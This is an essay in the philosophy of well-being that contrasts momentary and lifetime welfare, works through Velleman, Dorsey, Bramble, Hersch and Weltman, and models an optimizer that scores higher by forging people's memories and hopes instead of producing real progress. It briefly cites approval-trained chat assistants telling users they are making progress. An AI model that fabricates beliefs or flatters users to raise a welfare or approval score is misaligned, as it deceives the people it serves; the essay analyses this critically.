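# Fabricated memories of progress and the optimization of momentary welfare

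## Momentary welfare, lifetime welfare and the argument about memory

In the philosophy of well-being, *momentary welfare* is how well a person is doing at a given moment, and *lifetime welfare* is how well a person's life goes for them as a whole. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Some think a good life is one with enough good moments in it. Others think it also matters how the moments are connected, including whether the person learned from mistakes, whether their effort achieved anything, and whether things got better. Critics say that a powerful system that made people's moments as good as possible would ignore the value of a life that improves. One reply is that people remember their past and anticipate their future, so improvement already affects how good their moments are. The worry about that reply is that the system could create the memories and hopes directly,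 without the improvement.

Anna remembers ten years of learning the violin. She remembers the screeching first lessons, a teacher who kept her on one page of Bach for a month, an audition she failed and another she passed. She is proud of all this, and she expects to play better next year. In one version of the case, the ten years happened. In the other, Anna has never touched a violin, and a machine wrote the ten years into her memory while she slept last night. The two Annas feel exactly the same at breakfast, but the main theories of welfare disagree about whether they are doing equally well at that moment.

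A *trajectory* is the order in which better and worse times, efforts and results occur in a life. *Felt progress* is the experience of having grown or achieved something, whether or not one has. *Fabricated progress* is felt progress when that growth or achievement didn't happen, and the second Anna has plenty of it. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the action that scores highest on a fixed measure. It can do strange things to Anna without any malice if its range of actions is wide enough.

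Most theorists accept momentary welfare alongside lifetime welfare, according to Rosati's *The Normative Significance of Temporal Well-Being*, and ordinary talk relies on it. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, gives the example of Ronald Reagan asking American voters in 1980 whether they were better off than four years before. Nobody can answer that question with a theory of lifetime welfare alone. Ben Bramble, however, holds that lifetime welfare is the only genuine kind. If he is right, an optimizer of momentary welfare is trying to maximize something that does not exist, and the dispute about memory does not arise.

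### Three commitments about moments and lives

The view that a life's value is built up from its moments goes by the name of atomism, and its opponents are holists. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, breaks atomism into three commitments:

- (a) Moments come first. How well a life goes derives from how well its moments go, and not the other way round.
- (b) A moment's welfare depends only on that moment.
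- (c) Order does not matter. Three years worth 2, 5 and 8 come to 15 in whatever order they arrive. Adding is the usual rule, but averaging satisfies (c) too, because an average also ignores order.

Anyone who denies any of these claims is a holist to that extent. Claim (a) can vary somewhat. Bradley (2021) holds that the fundamental facts are about particular goods and evils, such as episodes of pleasure and pain, rather than about moments as such. This changes little for an optimizer, as long as each good fits inside a moment.

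Commitment (b) matters most here. Raibley words it strictly as the claim that welfare at a time depends only on the intrinsic properties of that time, and more loosely as the claim that nothing that occurs at any other time affects it. The *present-only view*, which the literature calls momentary well-being internalism, is that (b) is true. The *history-dependent view*, or momentary well-being externalism, is that (b) is false. On this view, how well Anna is doing at breakfast can depend on what really happened before breakfast, or on what will happen after it.

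A present-only theorist need not be an atomist. Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), accepts (b) but rejects (c). He holds that a person's current welfare depends only on the present, but that the value of a life depends on the story its events make up and can't be calculated from its moments by any formula. Raibley takes him to reject (a) as well, while Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, classes him among the holists who accept (a). The familiar hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, accept all three commitments.

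Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, gives up (b) instead, and his view doesn't require him to give up (a) or (c). His example is the Heisman Trophy, the annual prize for the best player in American college football. Someone who wanders into a theatre full of athletes and happens to win it may have a good moment, but Dorsey thinks it is surely less good than the same moment in the life of a player who worked for years to get there. The example is close to Anna's, except that the man who wandered in presumably knows that he did, so a defender of (b) can attribute the difference in value to what the two winners remember. That explanation isn't available in Anna's case, because both versions of her remember the same thing.

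Dorsey's position also shows that "add up the moments" and "look only at the moment" are separate instructions. An optimizer could sum momentary welfare and still count the ten years of practice if its measure of each moment took history into account.

Brown's *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* raises an objection to this. It describes an athlete who wins a trophy and a year later, at an anniversary party, behaves so insufferably that all his friends leave him. If later events can change the welfare of earlier moments, he may have been doing much worse on the day of the award than anyone could have known. Brown rightly finds this hard to believe. But someone could avoid the objection by letting only past events affect a moment's welfare, which is enough for the question about Anna's breakfast. Brown would reply that a sum which counts only the past still misses part of the value of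 a good trajectory, such as the value of a later success that makes up for early hardship.

### What can count as a present fact

Velleman distinguishes the present-only view from the view that only experiences count, though the two are easily confused. As he describes the ordinary idea of momentary welfare, it depends on a person's current circumstances, "whether experienced or unexperienced". Someone whose friends secretly despise her may be doing badly now without feeling any worse, because their contempt is as much a fact about the present as her good mood is.

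The narrower view is called the experience requirement. It holds that two people can differ in welfare only if their experiences feel different. Hedonists accept it, but a present-only theorist who is not a hedonist can reject it and count things like health, friendship and ability. On such a theory, Anna's present welfare can depend on whether the years really happened. If they did, she can play the page of Bach, but if they were fabricated, she can't, unless the machine also gave her the skill.

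Fabricated progress can therefore involve two false beliefs, one about the present and one about the past. Anna wrongly believes that she can play and that she practised for ten years. A sufficiently good machine makes the first belief true by installing the skill, but the second remains false.

If only experiences count, neither falsehood affects Anna's welfare at breakfast. On a present-only view that also counts abilities, the missing skill lowers her welfare. The missing years can lower it only on a history-dependent view. The optimizer may have a perfect log of what the machine did last night, but if it measures only present welfare, the log does not affect the score.

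Desire theories of welfare might offer a way round this, since Anna surely wants to have earned her skill and not just to have it, but that depends on when a satisfied desire benefits her. Bradley thinks the most plausible version for a desire theorist is that a person benefits at a time only if she has the desire and its object obtains at that time. Anna's wish to be able to play can meet this condition, but her wish to have practised cannot, because the practice, if it took place at all, is over. That wish therefore benefits neither Anna. Eden Lin has a more generous rule, on which the benefit comes at the time of the desire or of its object, whichever is later. This rule distinguishes the two Annas, since only one of them has the past she wants, but it does so by letting the past affect her present welfare, which is the history-dependent view again.

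Knowledge raises the same difficulty. Many philosophers count it among the good things in a life, and Raibley remarks that those who do may have to weaken (b). The violin example shows why, since one Anna knows that she practised and the other merely believes it, though nothing about the morning itself accounts for this difference.

### The memory reply and what it concedes

The *memory reply* holds that a sum over moments can reflect a trajectory because each moment includes memory and anticipation. *A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman 2022) gives the fullest version, which divides momentary welfare into three parts. The discrete part is whatever a person enjoys in the moment taken by itself. The retrospective part is the value the moment has in light of what came before, and the expectational part is the value it has in light of what the person expects, or could reasonably expect.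 Their example is Val, an actor who toils in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. The toil makes the award worth more to Val from that moment on, so an ordinary sum includes the extra value. This holds even if Val never thinks about the lean years, as long as Val could look back on them.

This is a good answer to the charge that a sum of moments must ignore improvement, but it is unclear what the retrospective part consists of. In some passages Hersch and Weltman appeal to the present fact of having toiled in the past. The second Anna did not toil, so on this reading her fabricated memory adds nothing to her welfare. But this present fact depends on the past. "She practised for ten years" need not be true of an atom-for-atom copy of Anna's morning, because the ten years themselves make it true. A theorist who counts this fact is therefore counting history, even though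 the fact is described in the present tense. Bradley makes a parallel complaint about the future. Paul wants all day to submit a paper by six, and he does. It was true all morning that he would get what he wanted, but Bradley sees no reason in that to say that Paul was already better off in the morning.

Elsewhere Hersch and Weltman give the other reading. To show that their view respects (b), they compare it to judging the painting in front of you better than one you saw yesterday. The comparison only has to be possible now, and anything else that made it possible "would serve just as well". This reading does prevent the past from mattering, but it also allows fabricated memories to count, because a memory that a machine wrote last night makes the comparison between then and now possible just as a real one does.

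Hersch and Weltman could answer that theirs is a framework, and that the theory of welfare used with it determines which memories count. That is fair, but one must still choose a theory, and (b) rules out any that counts true memories and discounts false ones, because such a theory is sensitive to what happened at other times.

### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the whole dispute fits into eight steps.

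1. An optimizer ranks its possible actions by the total momentary welfare they lead to, and its measure of each moment takes in only facts about that moment.
2. A life that improves can be better for the person than a life that declines, even if the two contain the same total. So the measure leaves trajectory out. This is the critics' charge, and its standard illustration is Velleman's pair of lives, one climbing and one sliding.
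3. People remember and anticipate. Improvement raises the welfare of the moments in which they do so, and the total registers it. This is the memory reply. Velleman's pair bears on it too, because if the reply succeeds, two such lives may never have had equal totals to begin with.
4. Given step 1, what raises the total in step 3 is felt progress, perhaps together with a skill the person now has. Whether the practice happened makes no difference.
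5. Felt progress can occur without progress. Nobody needs a memory-writing machine to test this. People who took a study course that did not work, and who remembered it as working, are evidence for it.
6. Where fabricating progress yields a higher total than bringing it about, the optimizer fabricates. A model of an optimizer that chooses what a person remembers and expects bears on this in principle. Chat assistants that companies train on users' approval, and that tell users they are making progress, bear on it in practice.
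7. Real progress is worth more to a person than fabricated progress that feels the same. The test is a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes, here including the memory of a career.
8. So the optimizer will sometimes give people the worse of two lives and score it as the better one.

Step 6 is less secure than it may look, because false memories can be exposed. If someone asks Anna to play at a wedding, the humiliation that follows is a run of bad moments, which lowers the total. If installing the skill is harder than teaching it, ten years of lessons may even be the optimizer's best option. Whether the step holds depends on what the system can do and how difficult each option is, which no theory of welfare can settle.

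A hedonist will reject step 7, and can do so consistently. Step 7 also divides the philosophers who care most about life stories. Raibley quotes Antti Kauppinen, who holds that the coherence that makes a life meaningful rests on the factual connection between what people did earlier and what they did later, not on any story, "true or fabricated", that they tell about themselves. On that view, the second Anna's life lacks something however she tells it. Connie Rosati locates the value in the person's own narrative self-understanding, which leaves much more room for a forged past to do a person good, at least until the forgery is discovered.

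The remaining option is to change the measure in step 1. One could adopt the whole history-dependent view, or add a single rule, a *truth condition*, under which felt progress counts toward welfare only if the progress happened. To apply this rule, the optimizer has to establish what happened during those ten years, which it can't determine from anything in Anna's head at breakfast.

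## Two lives with equal totals: whether memory and anticipation can carry the value of improvement

Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, goes through setbacks in early adulthood, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then runs into disasters in midlife and ends in a miserable old age. Velleman asks readers to suppose that each moment in one life matches an equally good or bad moment in the other, so that the totals are equal. He expects most people to say that the first life is still better. If they are right, lifetime welfare is not the sum of momentary welfare.

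The example works even if not everyone shares the preference, because Velleman claims only that it is a reasonable judgment to entertain. If lifetime welfare were a sum, preferring the improving life would be something like a mistake in addition, and it doesn't look like one.

He also appeals to how people read biographies. After the opening chapters, a reader knows how well the subject's first fifteen years went, but doesn't think of the subject as fifteen years ahead or behind. This argument is less persuasive because, as Hersch and Weltman point out, people take trouble to give their children good childhoods, which suggests that people value those years whatever happens later.

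Velleman doesn't think that lateness itself makes a good thing better. The philosopher Michael Slote compared a politician who reaches high office after years out of power with one who holds it young and never regains it, and explained our preference for the first career by a taste for goods that come late. Velleman instead imagines a politician who knows nothing else about his life and must choose whether to have ten successful years in his thirties or in his fifties. He suspects that the politician would care about where those years fit in the story of his life, and so would be indifferent until someone told him that the late success would complete a slow rise, or that the early one would come just before a collapse.

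Another of Velleman's examples compares two lives that each contain ten bad years of marriage followed by contentment. In one, you divorce and are soon happy with someone else. In the other, the same marriage becomes a happy one. You regard the bad years as a dead loss in the first life and as the foundation of your happiness in the second. Velleman stipulates that you are equally well off from day to day in both, and thinks that the second life may still be better. Someone who thinks a life's value is the sum of its momentary welfare can question that stipulation, because a person who regards ten years as a dead loss will probably feel bad about it at times, which would lower the first life's total.

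### Looking back and looking forward

The memory reply is strongest when it includes anticipation as well as memory. A woman who has climbed out of poverty looks back with relief and some pride, and hope may have made the bad years easier to bear. A woman who has lost everything misses what she had, and if she saw the losses coming, dread spoiled some of her good years. These feelings all occur at particular moments, so a sum of momentary welfare includes them. If two lives contain the same outward events in reverse order, the life that improves will therefore have the higher total.

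Fred Feldman gives a hedonist's answer in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), as Hersch and Weltman report in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. If people notice the direction their lives are taking, they feel pleased or distressed about it, and the hedonist has already counted those feelings. If they don't notice and feel nothing, Feldman finds it implausible that the direction affected how well their lives went. He thinks of pleasure as an attitude towards facts, so someone can take pleasure in the thought that her earlier pains were meaningful. That pleasure is good for her when she has the thought.

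Memory does not favour an improving life as obviously as it seems to. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* provides a way to check this with an example based on Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. Forwards Button lives in the usual order, with 2 units of welfare in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 as a young adult, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button goes through the same stages in reverse, so each life totals 52 units.

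If people enjoy remembering earlier stages in proportion to how good those stages were, memory adds more to Backwards Button's declining life, because his best years come first. The welfare he can look back on at each stage adds up to 150, against 58 for Forwards Button. Anticipation reverses these figures. If people enjoy remembering and anticipating equally, the two effects cancel exactly, because each man remembers or anticipates every stage from the other four.

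Fond memories and high hopes are therefore not enough. The reply works if people compare the present with the past, so that past hardship makes a warm kitchen more pleasant and past wealth makes a cold one worse. It also works if people care more about the future than the past, since the climber's hopes then outweigh the slider's memories. Both are plausible for many people, but some are happy remembering old triumphs. Hersch and Weltman accept that their two Buttons get equal enjoyment from looking back. They add that ordinary people differ from Backwards Button because an infant can't reminisce.

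A hedonist doesn't have to hold that a life's value is the sum of its pleasures and pains. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) defines hedonism as the claim that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives were equally well off, in every respect, in their lives considered as wholes. This definition leaves open how pleasures combine, and Bramble gives weight to their diversity. A hedonist of this kind could say that relief after hardship is a different pleasure from the contentment of someone who has never known hardship, and that a life containing both is better for the variety. They could then prefer an improving life for the kinds of feelings it contains, even if the totals were equal.

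### If the totals really are equal

Velleman's stipulation that the two lives have equal totals covers everything that goes into those totals. If relief and pride are good for the climber, her total already includes them, and something else in her life must be worse to compensate. For example, if looking back adds 6 units to her life and takes 6 from the slider's, she has to lose 12 units elsewhere to make the totals equal again, perhaps through a harsher childhood or a duller retirement. Anyone who still prefers her life needs a reason other than relief and pride, because the extra losses have cancelled them out.

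The hedonist can answer that readers don't do this subtraction. They agree that the totals are equal but still picture a contented old woman and a bitter one. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* reports that Feldman suspects two further confusions. People may confuse the pleasure of contemplating a life with the pleasure of living it, and a story of triumph is nicer to contemplate than a story of ruin. They may also confuse how good a life is for the world with how good it is for the person who lives it.

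Velleman anticipated a similar reply, that readers may assume joys and miseries are more intense in maturity than in childhood, and so never really accept that the totals are equal. He answers that people who prefer the life that improves wouldn't explain their preference this way. They would say that a life that gets better is better, other things being equal, than one that gets worse. But people often don't know what is behind their own judgments, so their explanation is weak evidence. His answer also doesn't address the assumption that matters here, about what the two people feel when they look back.

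But the hedonist's answer is too convenient, because the hedonist can use it to dismiss any preference for the improving life, however carefully someone has imagined the totals as equal. A better test would explicitly remove the feelings by describing a person whose life has declined and who doesn't mind.

### A man who does not mind his fall

Dorsey's example of such a person is O. J. Simpson, a celebrated American football player who went on to act and to commentate on sport. In his mid-forties he was tried for murder and acquitted, but many people thought he was guilty, and his reputation collapsed. He later went to prison in Nevada for another crime. Dorsey compares him with J. O. Nospmis, an invented woman whose name is Simpson's spelled backwards. She grows up amid gang violence, is suspected of murder when young, and goes to prison at 25 for a series of armed robberies. After her release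 she coaches basketball for troubled teenagers, works her way up to a leading university team, and ends her career as a popular broadcaster.

Dorsey then supposes that Simpson hates being in jail but isn't bothered at all that he used to be better off. A reviewer thought this far-fetched, and Dorsey replied that some people let the past go. He also supposes that neither Simpson nor Nospmis ever wanted a life that got better or worse over time. Even so, he thinks Nospmis has something good that Simpson lacks. If he is right, neither feelings about the shape of a life nor desires about it can fully explain why the shape matters.

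Bramble gives the hedonist some help by pointing out that people are poor judges of their own feelings. One of Bramble's examples is the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely denied being angry about washing the dishes when his wife could see the anger in his face. Simpson might feel his decline as a tension or flatness that he never identifies. Dorsey's stipulation excludes this, but a reader who imagines a fallen star saying that he doesn't mind may not quite believe him.

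Bramble also argues that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it affects how their experience feels. If success could benefit someone without being felt, it could do so after the person's death. But Vincent van Gogh's enormous posthumous success doesn't make his life seem any less unfortunate. Bramble admits that the argument isn't decisive, since posthumous benefits might exist but be slight. The example is still a problem for anyone who thinks later success redeems earlier hardship, because few people's efforts have led to as much success as van Gogh's. Someone could reply that the success has to come during the person's life, but Bramble would ask why that matters if the person doesn't have to feel the success.

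Dorsey's pair is also an unfair test of hedonism. Many readers believe that Simpson was a murderer, while Nospmis helps troubled teenagers and turns her own life around. Feldman's warning about confusing value for the world with value for the person applies here. A fairer pair might be two bakers, one who builds a thriving shop after an early bankruptcy and one who starts with a thriving shop and loses it. Neither dwells on the past. Many people would probably still prefer the first baker's life, though less firmly than they prefer Nospmis's to Simpson's.

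### Rising and falling pleasure on a machine

In another of Dorsey's cases, two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. One machine starts at a neutral level and increases the pleasure by a fixed step twice a year. The other starts with a lot of pleasure and reduces it at the same rate. Both people get the same total, and nothing else good ever happens to them. Dorsey can't see how the timing of the pleasure could matter. In a footnote, Velleman considers a similar case, a person who remains semiconscious and inactive from birth to death. Such a life has almost no story, and he allows that it would be only as good as the sum of its moments.

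If a rising line were good in itself, as Joshua Glasgow's view implies, the person on the rising machine would have the better life. Dorsey concludes that the shape of a life usually matters as a sign of something else, how the life's events are related. He mainly has in mind long-term projects that succeed or fail. Effort that leads to success often produces a rising line, but the pleasures of the machine produce one without either.

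Two sporting careers support this. Jack McKeon managed baseball teams for decades with moderate success before winning the World Series in 2003, in his seventies. John Riggins had his greatest moment in American football at 33 and later became a regional sports broadcaster. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just because his best year came late. Both men succeeded at what they set out to do, and football players peak earlier than baseball managers.

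But the machine case doesn't help decide between Dorsey and the hedonist. The two people have only the barest sensory pleasure, so neither enjoys remembering or anticipating. A hedonist who thinks that improvement matters only because people have feelings about it will also say that the order makes no difference here. Separating the two views requires a case in which the feelings are the same but the history is different.

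### What the trophy winner did before

Dorsey's Heisman Trophy example, which compares a trained player with an accidental winner, comes closer to this. He uses it to defend the history-dependent view against Velleman. Velleman argued that the relations between events affect the value of a life but can't affect how well a person is doing at a moment, so a sum of moments must leave something out. Dorsey denies that these relations can't affect momentary welfare, so he can still treat the value of a life as the sum of its moments.

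Dorsey thinks the value of a moment can also depend on what happens later. Simpson won the Heisman as a student, and in Dorsey's view the win was worth less to him at the time because of his later downfall. The same award, received with the same joy, would have been worth more if it had led to later success.

Antti Kauppinen has a more exact version that he calls the Narrative Calculus. As Hersch and Weltman set it out, the narrative value of an event is the product of three things:

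*how much the event contributes to the person's goals × how valuable those goals are apart from the story × how far the person's actions make success deserved*

The value of a life is the sum of these products over all its events. An athlete's painful training has positive value if it helps to win a championship and negative value if the athlete loses. So although the values of events add up, the value of a day's training depends on more than what happens that day. The formula doesn't include what the athlete remembers about the training.

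Dorsey also mentions Douglas Portmore, whose proposal resembles Velleman's idea that later success can redeem a misfortune. Portmore's proposal fits the history-dependent view but doesn't require it, because redeeming a misfortune could make some moment better, as Dorsey would say, or only the whole life better, as Velleman holds.

Hersch and Weltman think Kauppinen gives too much weight to luck. Their example is the fable of the ant that stores food for the winter while the grasshopper wastes its time. If a freak accident destroys the stores, the ant has still acted prudently, and Hersch and Weltman would credit its work with the success it could expect at the time. They compare this to judging an investment by its expected return. This approach works well for deciding whether the ant was sensible, but less well for assessing its welfare, because sensible work can still be wasted.

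### Brown's two objections

Brown first objects to letting the future affect how well someone is doing now, and he uses the example of the insufferable trophy winner to make this point. Dorsey has replied that the success of a long project seems to affect how valuable it was to work on it. Brown agrees, but says that the value may belong to the whole period without belonging to any single day in it. This seems right. Someone who spent ten years on a bridge that then collapsed may well call the decade a waste, but would hardly say that a particular happy Tuesday had been a bad day. If only the past counted, Dorsey would have to give up his claim about Simpson's Heisman.

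Brown's other objection is that Dorsey's view undermines the example that made people interested in the shape of a life. The two Buttons have 52 units each. If those totals leave out the value of how events are related, adding it might bring the climbing life to 58 and the sliding life to 46, and nobody needs a theory of life's shape to explain why 58 is better than 46. If the totals already include that value, the lives are equally good on Dorsey's view, and he has to give up the intuition he set out to explain.

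One could reply that the lives have equal totals before the adjustment for relations and unequal totals after it. Brown compares this to how prioritarians, who think benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people, can describe two populations as equal in welfare but unequal in moral value. He accepts that the reply is coherent. But someone who describes the example this way already assumes that Dorsey is right, so the example can't also be evidence for Dorsey's view. Dorsey himself argues that ordinary judgments about moments take history into account, which makes it unlikely that people were judging unadjusted totals when they first heard about the two lives.

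This removes one piece of Dorsey's evidence but not the Heisman example, which doesn't depend on equal totals. Brown's argument also applies to the memory reply, since relief and hope make the totals unequal too. But this isn't a problem for anyone who wants to explain the preference for a climb without treating shape as an extra good. Hersch and Weltman say openly that one can't change the slope of a life while keeping its total fixed, because the change also affects what the person can look back on and expect.

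### The case against the slope

*It's Not the Slope that Matters* offers further explanations of why people prefer a climb. At any given moment people want the better of the futures open to them, so someone choosing between a rise and a fall wants the rise. People also prefer to have bad things behind them, and many would rather have suffered something worse yesterday than suffer something bad tomorrow. Finally, they want as much welfare as they can get.

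None of these preferences is about the overall shape of a life. A person who slides halfway down and then starts to climb has a V-shaped life, and people are right to be glad about the second half. On the figures for the two Buttons, someone who lived Backwards Button's first two stages and Forwards Button's last three would get 80 units, against 52 for a steady climb. Hersch and Weltman also imagine a genie who offers to change history so that your last five years, which were miserable, were happy instead. If you are happy now, accepting would turn your climb into a flat line, but it would be very odd to refuse for that reason.

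Hersch and Weltman make a related point with Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", whose narrator takes a path she knows will end in tragedy for the sake of the good that comes first. She doesn't think the sad ending spoils her life, and they see no reason to call her mistaken.

These arguments are convincing against the idea that an upward slope is good in itself, which Dorsey also rejects. They give much less reason to think that real connections between efforts and results don't matter. Chiang's narrator can consider the events of her life in any order, but the events are real, and the genie actually changes what happened. A different genie could leave the five years of misery as they were and replace only your memory of them. Most people would consider this a much worse offer, even though the morning after would feel the same.

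### Which versions reward a forged memory

A hedonist who uses the memory reply has to treat the two genies' gifts as equally good from that morning on, provided the false memory is never exposed. Bramble's emphasis on varied pleasures doesn't change this, because a machine that can write one pleasant memory can write a variety of them. Feldman, however, describes a kind of hedonism that gives pleasure more weight when its object is true. On that version the two gifts can differ in value, but only because Anna really practised in one case.

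Hersch and Weltman apply their theory to an example from Owen King about an artist called Frances, whose work deals with poverty. In one life she has been poor, and in the other her parents supported her and she learned about poverty through research. King thinks the life of real poverty is better even though it contains less welfare. Hersch and Weltman answer that it contains more welfare, because being able to look back on the poor years makes her later achievements more valuable.

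Suppose that the poor years are worth 3 and the later success 25, for a total of 28, while the comfortable years are worth 10 and the later success 15, for a total of 25. If all that matters is that Frances can now make the comparison, a third life is better than both. In that life, her parents support her, and a machine later replaces her memories of comfort with memories of poverty. She gets 10 for the early years and 25 for the later ones, for a total of 35. On the history-dependent reading of their theory, the false memories add nothing.

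An optimizer can fabricate expectations too. If any hope counts, it can give people hope directly. Counting only reasonable hopes doesn't solve the problem, because whether a hope is reasonable depends on a person's evidence, and that includes fabricated memories. The second Anna remembers passing an audition, so she has good reason to expect to pass another.

The history-dependent view is less vulnerable to this. If a machine gave the accidental Heisman winner memories of years of training, he would feel like the player who trained, but the award would still lack the value that Dorsey thinks comes from the work. In Kauppinen's formula, training that never took place contributes nothing to any goal. However, Dorsey also accepts that the pleasure from his machines is good for the people who feel it. In a sum based on his view, the forger would therefore still get credit for the pleasure, and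 enough pleasure could outweigh the missing years.

Velleman insists that what is good for a person at a moment really is good for them, even if it adds nothing to their life as a whole. On his view, the second Anna's pride could therefore really benefit her at breakfast, even though her life is worse for lacking the ten years of effort that would have given the pride its place in her story.

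## An optimizer that chooses what a person remembers and expects

Dorsey quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin of two lives, each with five twenty-year stages. In one life, the person's welfare rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90. In the other, it falls from 90 to 10 through the same figures. Both lives add up to 250, so a simple sum of momentary welfare makes them equally good. Temkin points out that if the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, a simple sum would make it the better one. A life that stays at 50 throughout also adds up to 250.

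To add the memory reply to the example, suppose that people compare each stage's original figure, without bonuses, with the one before. Anyone who remembers a rise gains half the rise, and anyone who remembers a fall loses half the fall. Each step of the uphill life is a rise of 20, so the person gains 10 four times and the life scores 290. The downhill life loses 10 four times and scores 210, while the flat life stays at 250. The memory reply works in this model because a sum over moments now ranks the improving life highest. Temkin's extra 2 units make little difference, since a downhill life that ends at 12 scores only 213.

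The bonuses in any life add up to half the difference between its last stage and its first, whatever happens in between. A life that goes 10, 70, 30, 50, 90 therefore also scores 290.

Now suppose an optimizer can write memories, and at every stage it gives the person a memory of having just been at 10. Someone at 90 then gains 40, someone at 70 gains 30, and so on down to someone at 10, who gains nothing. The uphill and downhill lives contain the same five stages, so each gains 100 and scores 350. The flat life gains 20 five times and also scores 350. The bonus for improvement is therefore the same whether a life improves, never changes or gets steadily worse. Temkin's complaint about simple sums also applies again, because a downhill life that ends at 12 instead of 10 scores 353 and beats the uphill life.

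The optimizer still has an incentive to make people better off, because with the remembered past fixed at 10, each extra unit of welfare at any stage raises the score by 1.5. But the order of the stages no longer affects the score, so turning the downhill life into the uphill one, which added 80 units with true memories, adds nothing with forged ones. Forging memories also raises the score most for lives that are getting worse, adding 140 to the downhill life, 100 to the flat life and 60 to the uphill life.

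### What the three-way tie depends on

The tie at 350 needs several assumptions. The table gives the scores when some of them fail.

| | Uphill | Flat | Downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| True memories | 290 | 250 | 210 |
| Forged memories, free and undetected | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Forged in every stage except the first | 350 | 330 | 310 |
| Forged, with a bonus of at most 10 per stage | 290 | 300 | 290 |
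| Forged where it pays, at a cost of 15 per edit | 310 | 275 | 280 |
| Forged where it pays, with an average loss of 75 from discovery | 290 | 275 | 275 |

A person in the first stage has no earlier stage to remember, so the optimizer has to invent one. If it can't, a life that starts well misses a large bonus, and half of the original gap between the uphill and downhill lives remains.

The bonus also has to be linear, so that each additional unit of remembered rise adds as much as the one before. This is doubtful, because a woman who remembers twenty years of agony may be haunted rather than relieved. If the bonus were linear, the optimizer would have no reason to stop at a memory of 10, since a memory of 0 would bring every life to 375 and a worse memory would bring it higher still. If the bonus can't exceed 10 per stage, the flat life is best, because the uphill and downhill lives each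 contain one stage at 10 where the forged memory adds nothing. Those two lives still tie, as they would under any formula that compares each stage with the same invented past, because they consist of the same stages.

A penalty for editing partly restores the original order of the lives. If the penalty is 15 units per edit, the optimizer forges a memory only when the person gains more than that. In the uphill life it forges only the last two stages, since true memories already provide part of the gain. In the downhill life it forges four of the five. The uphill life scores highest, but the downhill life beats the flat one. Once the penalty exceeds 40, the optimizer forges nothing, and the scores return to 290, 250 and 210.

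The risk of discovery has a similar effect. Suppose the person has a one-in-four chance of finding out, and that finding out would reduce her welfare by 300 units, an expected loss of 75. Forging would add only 60 to the uphill life, so the optimizer leaves those memories alone and forges the rest. The chance of discovery could be high. A woman in the third stage of the downhill life recently had a welfare level of 70 and probably has photographs and friends from that time. The optimizer has to deal with all of them or keep erasing her doubts.

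### Writing hopes as well as memories

Suppose instead that memory has no effect, and that people gain half of any rise they expect in the next stage and lose half of any fall. With accurate expectations, the three lives again score 290, 250 and 210. If the optimizer makes everyone expect a welfare level of 90 in the next stage, all three score 350. To reach that score, even people in the last stage, who are about to die, have to expect another twenty years of life.

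False hope, unlike false memory, weakens the optimizer's reason to improve a person's present. Raising a woman from 50 to 60 adds 10 units to her present stage, but it also reduces her expected rise from 40 to 30, which takes away 5 because people gain half of an expected rise. If they gained all of it, the two effects would cancel, and the optimizer would have no reason to improve anyone's present. A miserable person with high hopes would then score the same as a contented person with nothing further to hope for.

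If the optimizer writes the memory of 10 and the expectation of 90, every stage gains 40, whatever the person's actual welfare. All three lives then score 450.

Expectations are harder to maintain than memories, because the person finds out what the next stage is like when it arrives. If disappointment lowers welfare by half of the shortfall, then after the first stage each new hope only offsets the disappointment from the last one, and the lives score 290, 270 and 250. The optimizer can prevent the disappointment by erasing the memory of having hoped for more, so false hope is much more useful to a system that can write memories than to one that can't.

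### When economists choose the beliefs

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem. George Loewenstein's *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987) credits Jeremy Bentham with the idea that anticipation is itself a pleasure or a pain. *Thoughts and Players*, by Molnar and Loewenstein, describes how mainstream economists then dropped the idea for about a century and treated beliefs only as a guide to decisions. Jon Elster and Loewenstein's *Utility from Memory and Anticipation* (1992) considers both memory and anticipation as sources of utility, the economists' word for how good something is for a person. In *Past and Future* (2024), Ray, Vellodi and Wang also let the memory of past consumption affect how well off someone is now.

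The closest model to the optimizer comes from Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). They use the word "felicity" for something like momentary welfare. In the simplest version, a person's felicity at a time is the sum of what they get from remembering past consumption, from consuming now, and from expecting to consume later. Well-being is then the average over a life:

*W = the expected value of (felicity in period 1 + … + felicity in period T) ÷ T*

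This formula uses two sets of probabilities. The person's own beliefs determine how much pleasure they take in anticipating the future, but the expected value outside the brackets uses the true probabilities, because those determine what will happen to them. The best beliefs are those that maximize W, given that the person acts on them.

These beliefs are usually too optimistic. Suppose a woman's new business has a 20 per cent chance of success. Each percentage point by which she overestimates that chance gives her 2 units of pleasure in advance, and the resulting bad decisions do harm equal to a tenth of the square of the overestimate. The first extra point gives her 2 units of pleasure and does only 0.1 units of harm, since someone who is almost right makes almost the right decisions. At 10 extra points she has gained 20 units and lost 10, and going further would do more harm than good.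 So she is best off believing that her chance is 30 per cent. Brunnermeier and Parker prove a general result of this kind for investors, who take more risk than they would with accurate beliefs or even bet in the opposite direction.

The best beliefs can be pessimistic about the world. In one of their examples, identical investors can bet for or against an asset that has a 75 per cent chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of them put the chance at 82 per cent and buy, while the other 22 per cent put it at 38 per cent and bet against it. Both groups overestimate the chance that their own bet will pay off.

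Brunnermeier and Parker also say that accurate beliefs would be best, for example, if well-being were measured only by what people consume at the time, leaving out memory and anticipation. This is awkward for the memory reply, which depends on the measure including both.

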